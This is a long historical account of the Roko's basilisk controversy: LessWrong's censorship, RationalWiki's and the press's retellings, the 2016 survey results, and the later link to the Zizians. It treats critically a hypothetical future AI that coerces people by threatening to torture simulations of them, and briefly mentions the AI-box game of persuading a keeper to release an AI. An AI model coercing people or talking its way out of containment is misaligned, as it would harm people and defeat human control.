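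The ban seems, however, to have made things worse for at least one of the vulnerable readers it was meant to protect. This user had read the original post without taking it seriously, and became severely distressed only later, when they saw a reference to the censorship and realised how seriously other people took the idea. They still did not think the argument worked, and blamed most of their suffering on existing anxiety, depression and isolation. The ban probably protected some people, but a handful of comments is too little evidence to tell which effect was larger.

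Another user in the thread thought it extremely unlikely that a future AI would punish anybody. But they said that worrying about it was already harming a few people, and that this harm alone might justify the censorship. Someone who disagreed with the policy compared the basilisk to *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry God*, an eighteenth-century sermon about hell that reportedly made listeners faint. They argued that if such frightening ideas exist, religions found them long ago, and that a site about clear thinking ought to be "looking for the Perseus for this Medusa".

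### Demands to restore the post

Some users wanted the post back, including one who said they were angry even though they had not written it. Another user argued that if a post raised the chance of an AI going wrong by a trillionth of a percent, keeping it was almost certainly not worth it.

A third user called this silly, arguing that nobody could estimate such a tiny effect or even tell whether it was positive or negative. The user added that deleting posts made the community look "slightly more like a bunch of paranoid nutjobs", which would make its work harder and so might increase the risk from AI. This is a good objection, and it applies to more than blog posts. Almost any act could conceivably affect the chance of extinction, so a rule against acts that might raise it very slightly could be used to forbid almost anything.

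One critic took that thought much further. He asked why people who would delete a post for this reason would not also punch somebody, or kill a million people, when their estimates favored it. He wondered whether Yudkowsky's movement was a bigger danger than AI, though he later called this nonsense he had written to provoke a response. He also announced he had a backup of the whole site, including the deleted comments.

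Around the end of October, a user called waitingforgodel declared in protest that he would raise existential risk by 0.0001%, or one in a million, each time LessWrong censored something. On 10 December he reported in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that Yudkowsky had censored a post and that he had carried out his threat twenty minutes later. His method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, in support of a law, which he did not name, that he expected American-style conservatives to like and that would make an unfriendly AI more likely to arrive first. He was also improving a program that detected deletions, and he planned a website to publish material as it was deleted.

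He denied that this was blackmail. He argued that he was changing the consequences of Yudkowsky's choices, just as a government does when it fines drivers $100 for not wearing a seat belt. He also claimed that his threat would reduce existential risk overall by discouraging harmful censorship.

Other users were appalled. One pointed out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an average of about 6,790 deaths:

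0.000001 × 6.79 billion people ≈ 6,790

This leaves out people who might have been born later, so by the forum's usual standards the figure would be far higher. His response was wildly disproportionate to the deletion of a blog post, even if he was right about the censorship. Users who agreed with him about the ban complained that he was handing Yudkowsky the moral high ground, and his post ended with a score of −75.

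The number was almost certainly fictional. Nobody could check whether waitingforgodel sent any emails, and nothing suggests that a few messages about an unnamed law could have had such a large effect. But the threat was a small test of the advice Yudkowsky had given under Roko's post. By waitingforgodel's account, Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the threat. He ignored it, but waitingforgodel said he would carry on, so refusing did not end the threat.

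### The first warnings about recruitment

The first detailed warning about the Institute's image came in August and did not concern the basilisk. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a graduate student in pure mathematics argued that Yudkowsky was putting people off by exaggerating his own importance. The example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one appeared.

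The student described how a claim like this could do damage. A listener who finds it absurd thinks worse of the speaker, and then of everything the speaker supports, including work on existential risk. Other people hear about that reaction and stay away to avoid being associated with a crank. The harm happens whether or not the claim is true, because outsiders cannot check it. An advocate with too little credibility can therefore leave the cause with fewer supporters than it would have had without him.

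The student's evidence was that most of the smart people they had met in graduate school who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student believed this had made those people less willing to think about existential risk. The sample was small and informal, and people who already found the subject ridiculous might have blamed Yudkowsky for a view they held anyway. But the Institute was looking for people like these, since its appeal for visiting fellows that year had asked for talented mathematicians.

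The student concluded that donating to the Institute probably made things worse, and urged donors to withhold money until the staff were more careful about what they said. Carl Shulman, then a fellow there, agreed that the Institute had done some harm to the cause but thought its overall effect was positive. The student understood Vassar's answer to be that people put off by such remarks were too irrational for their help to be worth having. The student acknowledged possibly having misunderstood him and invited him to clarify.

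If Vassar did hold this view, it was a bad guide to recruitment, because the instinct that makes a busy scientist dismiss Yudkowsky after one grandiose remark also protects them from many actual cranks.

The basilisk came up in the comments, where a recent arrival said that the student had, if anything, understated the problem. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded this person to take technological risks more seriously, so they were the sort of reader the forum hoped to win. They called the treatment of Roko "an extreme PR disaster" and were surprised that almost nobody on the site seemed to realise it. They thought a stranger who read about the episode would reasonably conclude that there was "some loony cult thing going on here", unless they also saw a lot of the site's better work. The commenter had wondered whether to go on posting there. They also thought that losing Roko was a loss in itself,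 since he was one of the few members whose writing appealed to outsiders.

A longer-standing reader said the affair had significantly lowered their estimate of the Institute's chances of success and made them consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. Both readers had seen plenty of the site's ordinary discussion but still had doubts.

Others replied that a cult would not tolerate this sort of criticism. Users then turned to lists of warning signs drawn up by anti-cult activists. One said that none of the lists fitted the movements popular on the site, such as cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Another applied two of the lists to LessWrong and concluded from both that it was probably a cult, partly because of Yudkowsky's sense of a special mission and partly because members told critics to go away and read his essays. A third thought that only one item on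 the same lists strongly applied, a leader focused on a single goal. That item also describes most charities. The lists did not settle whether LessWrong was a cult, but members were discussing the question within a month of the deletion, years before journalists did.

The student soon had second thoughts about the criticism. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted that October, they listed eight mistakes they had made. They had started the attack during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer, and had not shown it to anyone at the Institute first. After long conversations with Shulman, they decided that they had misunderstood some of its policies and not known about some of its more valuable work. In February 2014 they added a note to the original post saying that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and did not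 apply to the organisation as it was by then. They thereby withdrew much of their case against donating but largely kept their account of how an advocate can put people off.

### The December dispute about trust

In December users argued about what they should conclude when somebody they trust does something that looks absurd. Yudkowsky's defenders thought that, given his record of good judgment, his treating the idea as dangerous was some evidence that it was. They also pointed out that he had banned only one post, and that he could not justify the ban in public if doing so would spread the danger.

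His critics answered that clever people are often wrong, especially just outside the field they know best. One listed distinguished scientists with eccentric beliefs. Another user objected that anyone can collect such examples, and that the question is how often somebody with a good record is wrong. A few users then tried to work this out with probabilities.

They imagined a neighbour called Tim who tells you that aliens exist. Before he speaks, you think it equally likely that he is reliable or unreliable, and you put the odds against aliens at a million to one. If Tim is reliable, he has a 99% chance of reporting aliens when they exist and a 1% chance when they do not. If he is unreliable, he reports them half the time either way. Multiplying each starting weight by the chance of hearing his report gives the following:

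| | Tim is reliable | Tim is unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Aliens exist** | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| **Aliens do not exist** | 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 | 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 |

The right-hand column now outweighs the left by about 50 to 1, so Tim is almost certainly unreliable. The bottom row outweighs the top by about 342,000 to 1, so aliens are roughly three times as likely as before but still extremely improbable. One user had suggested lowering your trust in Tim first and then using the lower figure to judge his claim. Another pointed out that this counts the same evidence twice, because both changes should start from the original numbers.

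Both sides were therefore partly right, and how much you should change each belief depends on what you believed before. If you had thought aliens as likely as not before Tim spoke, the same calculation would raise their probability to about 75% and leave your trust in Tim unchanged. Somebody who had spent years reading about acausal trade could reasonably see the ban as a sign of danger and go on trusting Yudkowsky, while a computer scientist who had never heard of the subject would mostly conclude, also reasonably, that he was unreliable.

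The example also assumes that a reliable person rarely raises a false alarm. Yudkowsky later said that his policy was to remove anything that might be hazardous, and someone with that policy often raises false alarms. If a reliable Tim reported aliens in half of the cases where there were none, his report would barely change your opinion of him or of aliens. An outsider who knew about the policy would have had less reason to think that Yudkowsky believed Roko, but Yudkowsky had not explained it in 2010.

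One critic told Yudkowsky that the censorship made it much harder to get people outside his circle to treat friendly AI as a scholarly field. The critic had noticed that people who defended the ban tended to be close to the Institute, while those who opposed it mostly were not, and suggested that Yudkowsky's position there led him to underestimate the damage. Yudkowsky had earlier asked whether the critic's theory required him and several other long-standing members to be missing something obvious.

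A RationalWiki contributor who joined the argument accepted that there might be a good explanation for the ban, but said that outsiders, whose money and attention the Institute needed, were entitled to see it step by step before they believed it. Without such an explanation, he said, the Institute looked like any other group of cranks competing for support. He predicted that the episode "will be in every history of the site forever".

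## 2011 to 2015: how outside accounts formed while the topic was banned

RationalWiki's volunteer writers did a lot to make that prediction come true. LessWrong banned discussion of the argument, so anyone who had heard a rumour about it had to look elsewhere, which for several years mostly meant RationalWiki.

### RationalWiki's article

RationalWiki's editors first mentioned the basilisk in their article about LessWrong. Distressed LessWrong readers then began emailing them for help with an idea that the forum refused to discuss. According to the separate article, *Roko's basilisk*, the editors created it for these readers because almost no other site discussed the subject. LessWrong users had been calling Roko's text "the Forbidden Post", and the name "Roko's basilisk" only began to trend in Google searches in late 2012.

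By June 2014, a month before the press took up the story, the article's main claims were circulating. A post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), repeated three of them. It said that some people who knew LessWrong's ideas had suffered "serious psychological distress" over the basilisk, and that some LessWrong posters were trying to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them and torture the copy. It also said that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but would not explain why.

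The first two claims appear almost word for word in a 2021 version of the article. That version also says that people could be distressed even when "fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". The MetaFilter post has an ellipsis at that point, so the poster may have cut the qualification. The editors revised the third claim, replacing the complaint that Yudkowsky would not explain himself with his statement that the chance of a friendly AI behaving this way was about zero.

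The full article also has a section for frightened readers, which is probably its most useful part. The editors repeated several of the usual objections and added that nobody has to obey a decision theory that gives terrible results. They suggested spending time with people who had nothing to do with LessWrong and, if that was not enough, seeing a therapist. Meanwhile, LessWrong's moderators were deleting threads that, according to RationalWiki, consisted largely of counterarguments, so the ban made refutations harder for frightened readers to find.

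RationalWiki also kept a copy of Roko's post. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites that copy and notes that LessWrong had deleted the original. A 2016 survey asked LessWrong readers where they had read the argument. Of the 1,590 who answered, 314 named RationalWiki, almost as many as the 323 who named Roko's post. Only 71 named a news article.

The RationalWiki article gives no sense of scale. "Some LessWrong posters" could mean three people or three hundred, and the claim about erasing evidence rests on a single footnote. LessWrong's own wiki page, also called *Roko's basilisk*, later blamed RationalWiki for spreading the assumption that the forum's users accepted the argument. But for years nobody could post a correction on LessWrong itself. The commentator Mitchell Porter, whom RationalWiki quotes, attributed the basilisk's legend to the way "the whole topic was hurriedly hidden away."

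About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky started an uncensored thread on Reddit where LessWrong users could discuss the basilisk, and he took part in it. He also tried to rename the basilisk "the Babyfucker", but the name did not catch on. RationalWiki's editors complained that he kept telling his opponents their arguments were flawed without giving his own, apparently because he still thought some of his were unsafe to publish. Readers looking for a plain rebuttal would have found a better one on RationalWiki.

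### Slate, July 2014

The story reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when David Auerbach, a columnist at the online magazine Slate, published *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. Its subtitle was about why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out by the basilisk. Auerbach accurately quoted Yudkowsky's outburst at Roko, which was good evidence that the forum's founder had reacted very badly.

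It was poor evidence about anyone else. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the main reply from LessWrong's side, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, objected that Auerbach described the forum's users as freaked out without asking how many of them believed the argument. Auerbach also suggested that believing the argument "may simply be a 'referendum on autism'". Bensinger read this as a claim that many users accepted Roko's reasoning, and did so because they were autistic.

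The 2016 survey allows a rough check of that suggestion. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the difference was much larger for respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Feeling anxious about an argument is different from believing it, and the respondents were self-selected. Still, the idea seems to have troubled mainly people prone to anxiety.

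Bensinger also complained that readers of Slate and RationalWiki would not learn that professionals work on Newcomb's problem. He compared them to people who first hear of string theory from an article that mocks it, and conclude that only hobbyists on a physics forum discuss it. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem for forty-five years by then, and still disagreed. A journalist may reasonably find the subject silly, but readers should still know about this work.

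Auerbach distrusted Yudkowsky's circle for its "messianic ambitions" and its money, and wrote that he worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". This part of his case did not depend on how many people believed in the basilisk.

### How one person's nightmares became several breakdowns

Auerbach made a more specific claim, which he attributed to Yudkowsky. He wrote that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and had brought them "to the point of breakdown". The claim has a complicated history:

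| Year | Account | Who suffered | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Roko's post | One person at the Singularity Institute | "Terrible nightmares" |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky's deletion notice | "At least some readers" | "Actual psychological damage" |
| 2012 | *New York Observer* | One reader | A nervous breakdown, according to rumour |
| 2014 | Slate | Several LessWrong users | Nightmares, and nearly a breakdown |
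| 2021 | Wikipedia | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns |

Roko's sentence was about one anonymous person who already had the nightmares when Roko wrote his post, so the post cannot have caused them. Yudkowsky copied the sentence into his furious reply, and at least one LessWrong user later mistook it for Yudkowsky's own words.

The plural probably comes instead from the notice Yudkowsky left when he deleted the thread, which RationalWiki reproduces. It said that the post had harmed "at least some readers". He thought this was reason enough to remove the post even if everything in it was false. So Auerbach did not invent the idea that Yudkowsky had spoken of several victims. But Yudkowsky did not say how many there were or what had happened to them, and "psychological damage" could mean anything from a few bad nights to a serious illness.

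The claim about a breakdown seems to come from gossip. In 2012 the *New York Observer* reported a rumour that LessWrong had removed the discussion "after a reader had a nervous breakdown". Auerbach's sentence seems to combine all three accounts, though nobody has established which of them he used.

In October 2021, LessWrong users noticed that Wikipedia's article went further, saying Yudkowsky had stated that the basilisk caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. It cited Slate, a source that did not mention breakdowns, and the *Observer*, which had reported the rumour. A former Wikipedia administrator argued that none of them supported the statement and that the whole story was a garbled version of Roko's remark about one person. This was a little unfair to Wikipedia's editors, since Slate's wording is close to theirs, but Slate had no good source for it either.

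One participant insisted that the claim could not be removed without a quotation of Yudkowsky denying it. Another replied, correctly, that nobody can provide a citation showing that a person never said something. The former administrator added that Wikipedia's rules place the burden of proof on whoever wants to include a claim. If the burden fell on whoever wanted to remove a claim, almost any rumour could stay in an encyclopedia indefinitely.

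The Slate version still circulates. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces a passage by Carl Brown, of the Internet of Bugs channel, that quotes Auerbach's sentence in full. The blogger also discusses what had "terrorized all these True Believers". Some people did suffer, but the handful who described their distress in December 2010 did not amount to a group of terrified believers.

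### How an argument against the AI became an appeal to help it

The second error is simpler and more damaging to the Institute. Roko had argued that nobody should build an AI that would punish its own supporters. But in 2015, Bensinger found that RationalWiki's article introduced the basilisk as an argument used to persuade people to accept "singularitarian ideas, or even donate money to them". The editors did not say who had used it that way, and Bensinger had never seen anyone cite an example.

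Other sites gave similar accounts. A writer at Outer Places attributed to Roko the claim that "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". A Business Insider article from August 2014 ended with the moral "You better help the robots make the world a better place". Otherwise, its writer explained, the robots would kill you for getting in their way. The article kept the strangest part of Roko's idea, that the AI doing the punishing is trying to improve the world. But its moral is the reverse of Roko's, and his AI tortures people rather than simply killing them.

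Bensinger suspected "citogenesis", in which an unsupported statement in a reference work spreads to news articles and so comes to look well sourced. He presented this as his best reconstruction, and the evidence for it is mostly that the accounts resemble each other. RationalWiki was easy to find and older than the press coverage, so he may well be right. But a hurried writer could also have reached the same conclusion independently. If you believe that a future AI will torture everyone who fails to help it, the obvious response is to help, and you have to read Roko's comments to learn that he concluded something different.

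RationalWiki's editors recalled that the Institute had once claimed to save eight lives for every dollar donated, and Roko's paragraph is about donors who give less than all their spare income. Somebody who knew only these two facts would naturally, but mistakenly, suspect a scheme to frighten people into donating.

RationalWiki's editors had less excuse. David Gerard, a prolific RationalWiki editor, was the user whose objection had prompted Roko to side with the mob, so at least one editor had seen Roko's answer, though this does not show who wrote the introduction. By 2021 the editors had dropped the suggestion that people *used* the argument to raise money, and the body of the article correctly explained that Roko was pointing out a flaw in CEV. But the introduction still described the basilisk as a reason to support singularitarian ideas financially, and many readers of a long article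 read only the introduction.

Bensinger thought the difference mattered because owning a blog where somebody once posted a bad argument is embarrassing, but using a bad argument to extort money is a serious wrong.

The 2016 survey offers a little evidence on whether the basilisk brought in any money. Respondents who thought Roko's argument was correct were about twice as likely as the others to have donated to the Institute. But they had given $6,601 in total, around 5% of all the donations respondents reported, and they were around 5% of the people who answered the question about the argument. People who worry a lot about AI are likely both to donate and to take the basilisk seriously, so the higher rate of giving does not show that fear of punishment led anyone to donate. A single false report of a large donation could also have changed the totals.

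### Yudkowsky's replies and the xkcd comic

Yudkowsky responded to the new attention on 4 August 2014, four years after the deletion, in a Reddit forum about the future. He gave his reasons for the deletion and admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had failed to make clear that his anger did not mean he agreed. He said he would have kept quiet if he had known how the affair would grow. Some LessWrong users praised the reply. One wanted to repost it as an article on LessWrong with "the sarcasm slightly toned down", and another said that it cleared things up and that Yudkowsky should have written it earlier.

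In the same months, Yudkowsky was removing people from LessWrong's Facebook group. One of them said that several members had lost access without warning, and that they had all taken part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been banning everybody who made stupid comments, because the group was giving outsiders a terrible impression. He said people who mocked the basilisk were only one target, though "a perfectly legitimate" one. Another banned member had spent months wondering what they had done wrong. Banning people who had been discussing an article about censorship was bound to look like more censorship, whatever their comments were like.

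In November 2014, the popular web comic xkcd took up the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky's game in which one player pretends to be an AI and tries to persuade the other to let it out of its box. In the comic, the AI likes its box and persuades the person who let it out to put it back. The basilisk appears only in the text shown when a reader hovers over the picture, where the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, jokes about building an AI that will torment everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people".

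The joke neatly reverses Roko's threat, and the only factual claim in it to correct is the suggestion that such people exist. It mattered because it sent a large new audience to Google, where RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly" at the top, according to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. Another commenter was annoyed that many people would now first meet the AI-box experiment together with a far less important idea, and with advice to laugh at it.

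Yudkowsky responded with a twelve-paragraph comment on Reddit's xkcd forum, much of it about RationalWiki, which the comic had not mentioned. A moderator removed the thread under the forum's rule about being nice and told him not to bring his "personal vendetta" there. An edited version of the comment later reappeared, along with much of the discussion. By then, users of a forum that collects Reddit quarrels had found the thread.

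Many of his readers thought he had handled it badly. One wrote that his answers on the subject always had a hint of outrage, and drafted an amused apology for him that admitted everybody had overreacted and pointed visitors to better work. Another saw no sense in attacking RationalWiki when nobody had brought it up. A third thought critics would fault him whatever he did, calling silence evasive, a joke unrepentant and a serious answer obsessive. But the same readers had received the August reply fairly well, so tone seems to have made some difference.

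The most popular suggestion was to sell little plush basilisks to raise money for the Institute, and to offer one to anyone who accused LessWrong of being terrified. Yudkowsky also joked that if future superintelligences punished people for discussing the basilisk, the punishment would be an eternity of forum posts about it.

A more serious exchange was about who was to blame for RationalWiki's influence. One user argued that even if its article misrepresented the argument, Yudkowsky could not fairly complain that people learned about it there, since he had kept the discussion off LessWrong for years. Someone objected that causing a problem does not take away your right to criticise people who make it worse. Both can be right, because RationalWiki's editors were responsible for their mistakes even though Yudkowsky was responsible for the lack of a better account.

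### Bensinger's correction and the end of the ban

One commenter on the comic suggested that LessWrong publish a page explaining what its users actually thought. LessWrong published one eleven months later, in October 2015. Bensinger announced the wiki page in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, and mentioned near the end that the ban was no longer in effect. Moderators could still delete or discourage especially low-quality discussions.

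The ban had been weakening for some time before the announcement. The thread about the xkcd comic had 234 comments, many of them openly about the basilisk, and moderators left it up. But one participant was still unsure whether the ban applied, so the announcement was useful even if it mostly confirmed what had already happened.

Bensinger's main correction was that the forum's users had never generally accepted Roko's argument. Anyone with a few points from other users could post on LessWrong, and commenters had promptly rejected Roko's post, both as a reason to support work on AI safety and as a reason to oppose it. He put much of the blame for the legend on LessWrong's moderation. Outsiders had tried to piece the story together from rumours and half-understood logs, while the ban prevented the people who could have corrected them from discussing it.

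The best rejoinder is in the comments under his post. One user agreed that almost nobody accepted Roko's argument as he had written it, but said that many users had thought *something* along those lines was plausible, and that Yudkowsky had thought so strongly enough to ban the subject. By this reasoning, critics could fairly mock LessWrong for finding the basilisk plausible, but not for believing in it.

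A commenter answered that a careful programmer adds protections against faults nobody has found, and that German nuclear power stations even train office staff to avoid paper cuts because they want a culture of safety everywhere. The critic replied that a careful programmer also shows the code to other experts, and that keeping it secret while looking for mistakes alone makes it less safe. This reply is persuasive if the danger is a flaw in a plan for AI, which more readers might help find, but less so if reading the argument is itself the danger, as Yudkowsky feared.

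Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky is not LessWrong, and that taking acausal trade seriously as a theoretical possibility is different from panicking about blackmail. Both points are correct, but the ban was the forum's official policy for five years, and outsiders could reasonably judge the forum by its policies. Bensinger's reply is clearly right about Yudkowsky. Whether it is right about "many users" depends on what those users thought, and nobody had measured that while the ban lasted.

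### How many users believed the argument

The nearest thing to a count of opinion from the early period comes from an exchange in December 2010, when one user listed four people, including Yudkowsky and Roko, who thought the idea too dangerous to discuss, and three who disagreed. Another user added two names to those who disagreed. Somebody proposed a poll, but none was held. When users later discussed adding a question to the forum's survey about how Yudkowsky had handled the affair, one objected that people would be tempted to criticise him just to show that they were not in a cult.

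Individual reports suggest that few people took the idea seriously. The Wikipedia article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Gwern, a well-known LessWrong writer, as saying that only a few users seemed to. RationalWiki found one former Institute employee who did. Michael Anissimov, who had been its advocacy director but no longer spoke for it, said in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously".

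The 2016 survey was the first to include a question about Roko's argument. Of the 1,469 people who answered it, 75 (5.1%) said the argument was correct, 339 (23.1%) said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) said it was wrong. The 5.1% may be too high, because some people give absurd answers to any survey and this one had no control question to measure how many. Eight respondents said both that the argument was correct and that they did not know what it was.

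The figure could also be too low. Believers might have hidden their opinion or skipped the section, although only eight people skipped it and then went on to the next question. Anyone the basilisk had driven away from LessWrong by 2016 would probably not have taken the survey. The respondents had also had six years to hear counterarguments, so their answers are weak evidence of how readers felt in the first weeks.

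Anxiety was more common than belief, but it was usually brief. About a fifth of respondents had felt some, including 189 who said they worried about everything. Of the 1,518 people who said how long they had worried, 714 had not worried at all and 711 had stopped within about an hour. The other 93 worried for a day or more, including 13 (under 1% of the 1,518) who worried for at least a month.

The answers also give the rejoinder some support. The survey asked whether thought experiments *like* the basilisk were dangerous, and 199 of 1,509 people (13%) said they were, at least partly because of decision theory. That is well above the share who accepted Roko's argument, so a minority of users did share Yudkowsky's suspicion that some version might work. A larger group, 253 people, thought such ideas were dangerous because they make everybody involved look foolish.

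## 2015 to 2026: the basilisk in the press as evidence of a cult

In October 2015, the month the ban officially ended, the Canadian musician Grimes released a video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". One of its characters is Rococo Basilisk, a pun on Roko and rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style. Grimes said that an AI would torture this character forever, but that she was also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". For most of the next decade, writers outside the rationalist community usually treated the basilisk as a joke or a curiosity. Their tone changed in 2025, after police linked a group on the edge of that community to six deaths.

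### Grimes and Elon Musk

Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018. He looked it up online, found that Grimes had used it first, and wrote to her on Twitter. She later said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. They began dating and went to the Met Gala, a celebrity fashion event in New York, together that May. Vice published an explanation of the basilisk for readers who wanted to know what had brought the couple together.

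Musk already had a small part in the story, because Roko had mentioned him in the original post. The coverage was lighthearted, though a hostile writer could have used Musk's well-known distrust of AI to argue that a very rich man had got his fears from a forum's horror story. The Conversation asked whether the couple's fondness for making fun of AI had already led them astray, and suggested that their romance might be the AI's way of deterring others.

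The Conversation's version of the argument also differed from Roko's. In it, the AI tortures people who "opposed or resisted its creation", whereas Roko's AI punishes supporters who gave too little. A reader who had never supported AI research would have more to fear from this version than from the original.

Grimes returned to the joke with a later song, "We Appreciate Power". According to its press release, future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and be "less likely to delete your offspring". A play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran at a fringe festival in Washington in 2018, and a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* referred to the idea. None of these works attacked people worried about AI.

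### Singler's study and Millar's thesis

Two weeks after Vice's article, Beth Singler's study *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* appeared in the journal *Implicit Religion*. Implicit religion means commitments that take a religious form, even though the people who hold them may not think of them as religious. A mild example might be a football supporter who never misses a match and always wears the same lucky scarf.

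Singler drew heavily on online writing. Her sources include RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's furious reply, his comments from 2014 and the Slate article. She also used threads, such as "Slaying the Basilisk with Sitizens Mirror", from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, where people were still proposing ways to defeat it in 2015. Another source describes "The Game", an internet joke in which you lose by remembering that you are playing.

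In an interpretive analysis, she traced the influence of older religious arguments on Roko's and examined how the community reacted. She concluded that the community's expectation of the Singularity as a being with its own will is an example of implicit religion. She saw a tension in the community, which was openly atheist and set its ideal of perfect rationality against religion, but kept returning to religious stories.

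Roko's AI does resemble God, in that it is good and all-powerful, raises the dead and judges them by what they gave. But close reading cannot show how many people held these expectations, and the 2016 survey suggests that few accepted the argument. There is also an ordinary reason to expect an AI to have a will of its own, in the limited sense of choosing actions to reach a goal, since a chess program already does this. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion as an event, whereas Singler uses "the Singularity" as a name for the AI itself, which makes the idea sound more like God.

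Singler used the basilisk as evidence about people on LessWrong, but "implicit religion" is a much milder description than "cult" and could apply to plenty of harmless hobbies. The BBC took a similar approach in August 2019, when it included the basilisk in an article on the future of religion.

The philosopher Isabel Millar discussed the basilisk in her doctoral thesis, *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which became a book the following year. She compared the AI to the God of the Old Testament, who is "nice, but only if you deserve it", and wrote that it tortures people for "the sin of putting him at existential risk". In Roko's post, the existential risks were threats to humanity, and the AI wanted donors to reduce them because it cared about people. Making the AI self-interested fits Millar's comparison with a jealous God but leaves out the utilitarian calculation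 that Roko was attacking.

James Felton quoted Millar in his March 2025 IFLScience article *Roko's basilisk*. He presented the idea as a curiosity, called it "a little silly to worry about in the literal sense", and ended with a joke about paperclips. He also repeated the mistake of attributing Roko's sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky. He did not mention the shooting two months earlier that had made the basilisk a crime story.

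### The Zizians and Ziz LaSota's fear

On 20 January 2025, US Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car on a highway in northern Vermont. He and one of the occupants, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the shooting that followed. Investigators linked the people in the car to a small group of radical vegans, many of them computer scientists, and to earlier deaths in California and Pennsylvania.

Outsiders call the group Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. Its members reject the name. Michelle Zajko, one of those in jail, denies that they are a cult. NH Journal quotes her as complaining that the press had made them into "Satan's lapdogs, the Devil, & the Manson family all rolled into one".

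LaSota studied computer engineering and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. She attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute in 2010, co-founded CFAR.

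LaSota later turned against CFAR and the Institute, by then called MIRI. She and her friends accused both organizations of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019 police arrested four of the group at a protest outside a CFAR retreat.

Christopher Beam reported in the *New York Times* in July 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. He quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe all the unfriendly AIs would join forces and torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

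This is close to the opposite of what Roko described. His AI was friendly, and it punished people who did too little to save the world. LaSota feared that unfriendly AIs would punish her for trying. Believing Roko's threat would give someone a reason to work harder on AI risk, while believing LaSota's would give them a reason to stop.

The same objection defeats both, because LaSota knew no more than Roko's readers did about what future AIs would do. But she was still afraid, so knowing the forum's decision theory evidently did not protect her.

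### How the press used the case

Eleven days after the Vermont shooting, Max Read, who writes a newsletter about the internet, asked in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (2025) why rationalism had been "a breeding ground for so many cult-like objects". *Reason* magazine wrote of California's "Rationalist-Linked Death Cult". The headlines in the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* both began with people who wanted to save the world from AI and ended with killings. A reader who saw only the headlines might reasonably have thought that the fear of AI had led to the deaths.

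Salamon's comment in the *New York Times* was more damaging because she was an insider. She described an "all-or-nothing thing" in which AI either brings utopia or kills everybody, and said this was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

The belief she described is common among people who worry about AI and have never hurt anyone, though her remark is often cited as being about the Zizians. The danger she pointed to is that if everyone's survival depends on what a few people do, then sleep, friends, money and the law can all start to look unimportant. Roko's essay about the strain of being a committed donor described a milder form of the same problem.

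A belief with stakes this high can also be correct. Some physicists in the 1940s believed their work would decide a world war. Salamon was describing what the belief can do to people, which isn't evidence about how likely AI is to kill everybody.

### Six deaths and the charges

The usual phrase "linked to six deaths" covers very different events. Two of the dead were members or associates of the group, and the authorities say the people who shot them were under attack.

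| Who died | What prosecutors allege | Where the case stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emma Borhanian, an associate, November 2022 | Members attacked Curtis Lind, their landlord in California, and he shot her. Two of them face a murder charge because the attack led to her death | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle murdered them in Pennsylvania | Charged in June 2026. She has denied any role |
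| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Another associate killed him before he could testify about the attack | Awaiting trial |
| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut opened fire on Maland, and another agent shot Bauckholt | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

By autumn 2026, no court had convicted anyone of these killings. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven people were in jail in three states that February, all awaiting trial. Prosecutors did not charge Zajko with murdering her parents until four months later. She had earlier suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

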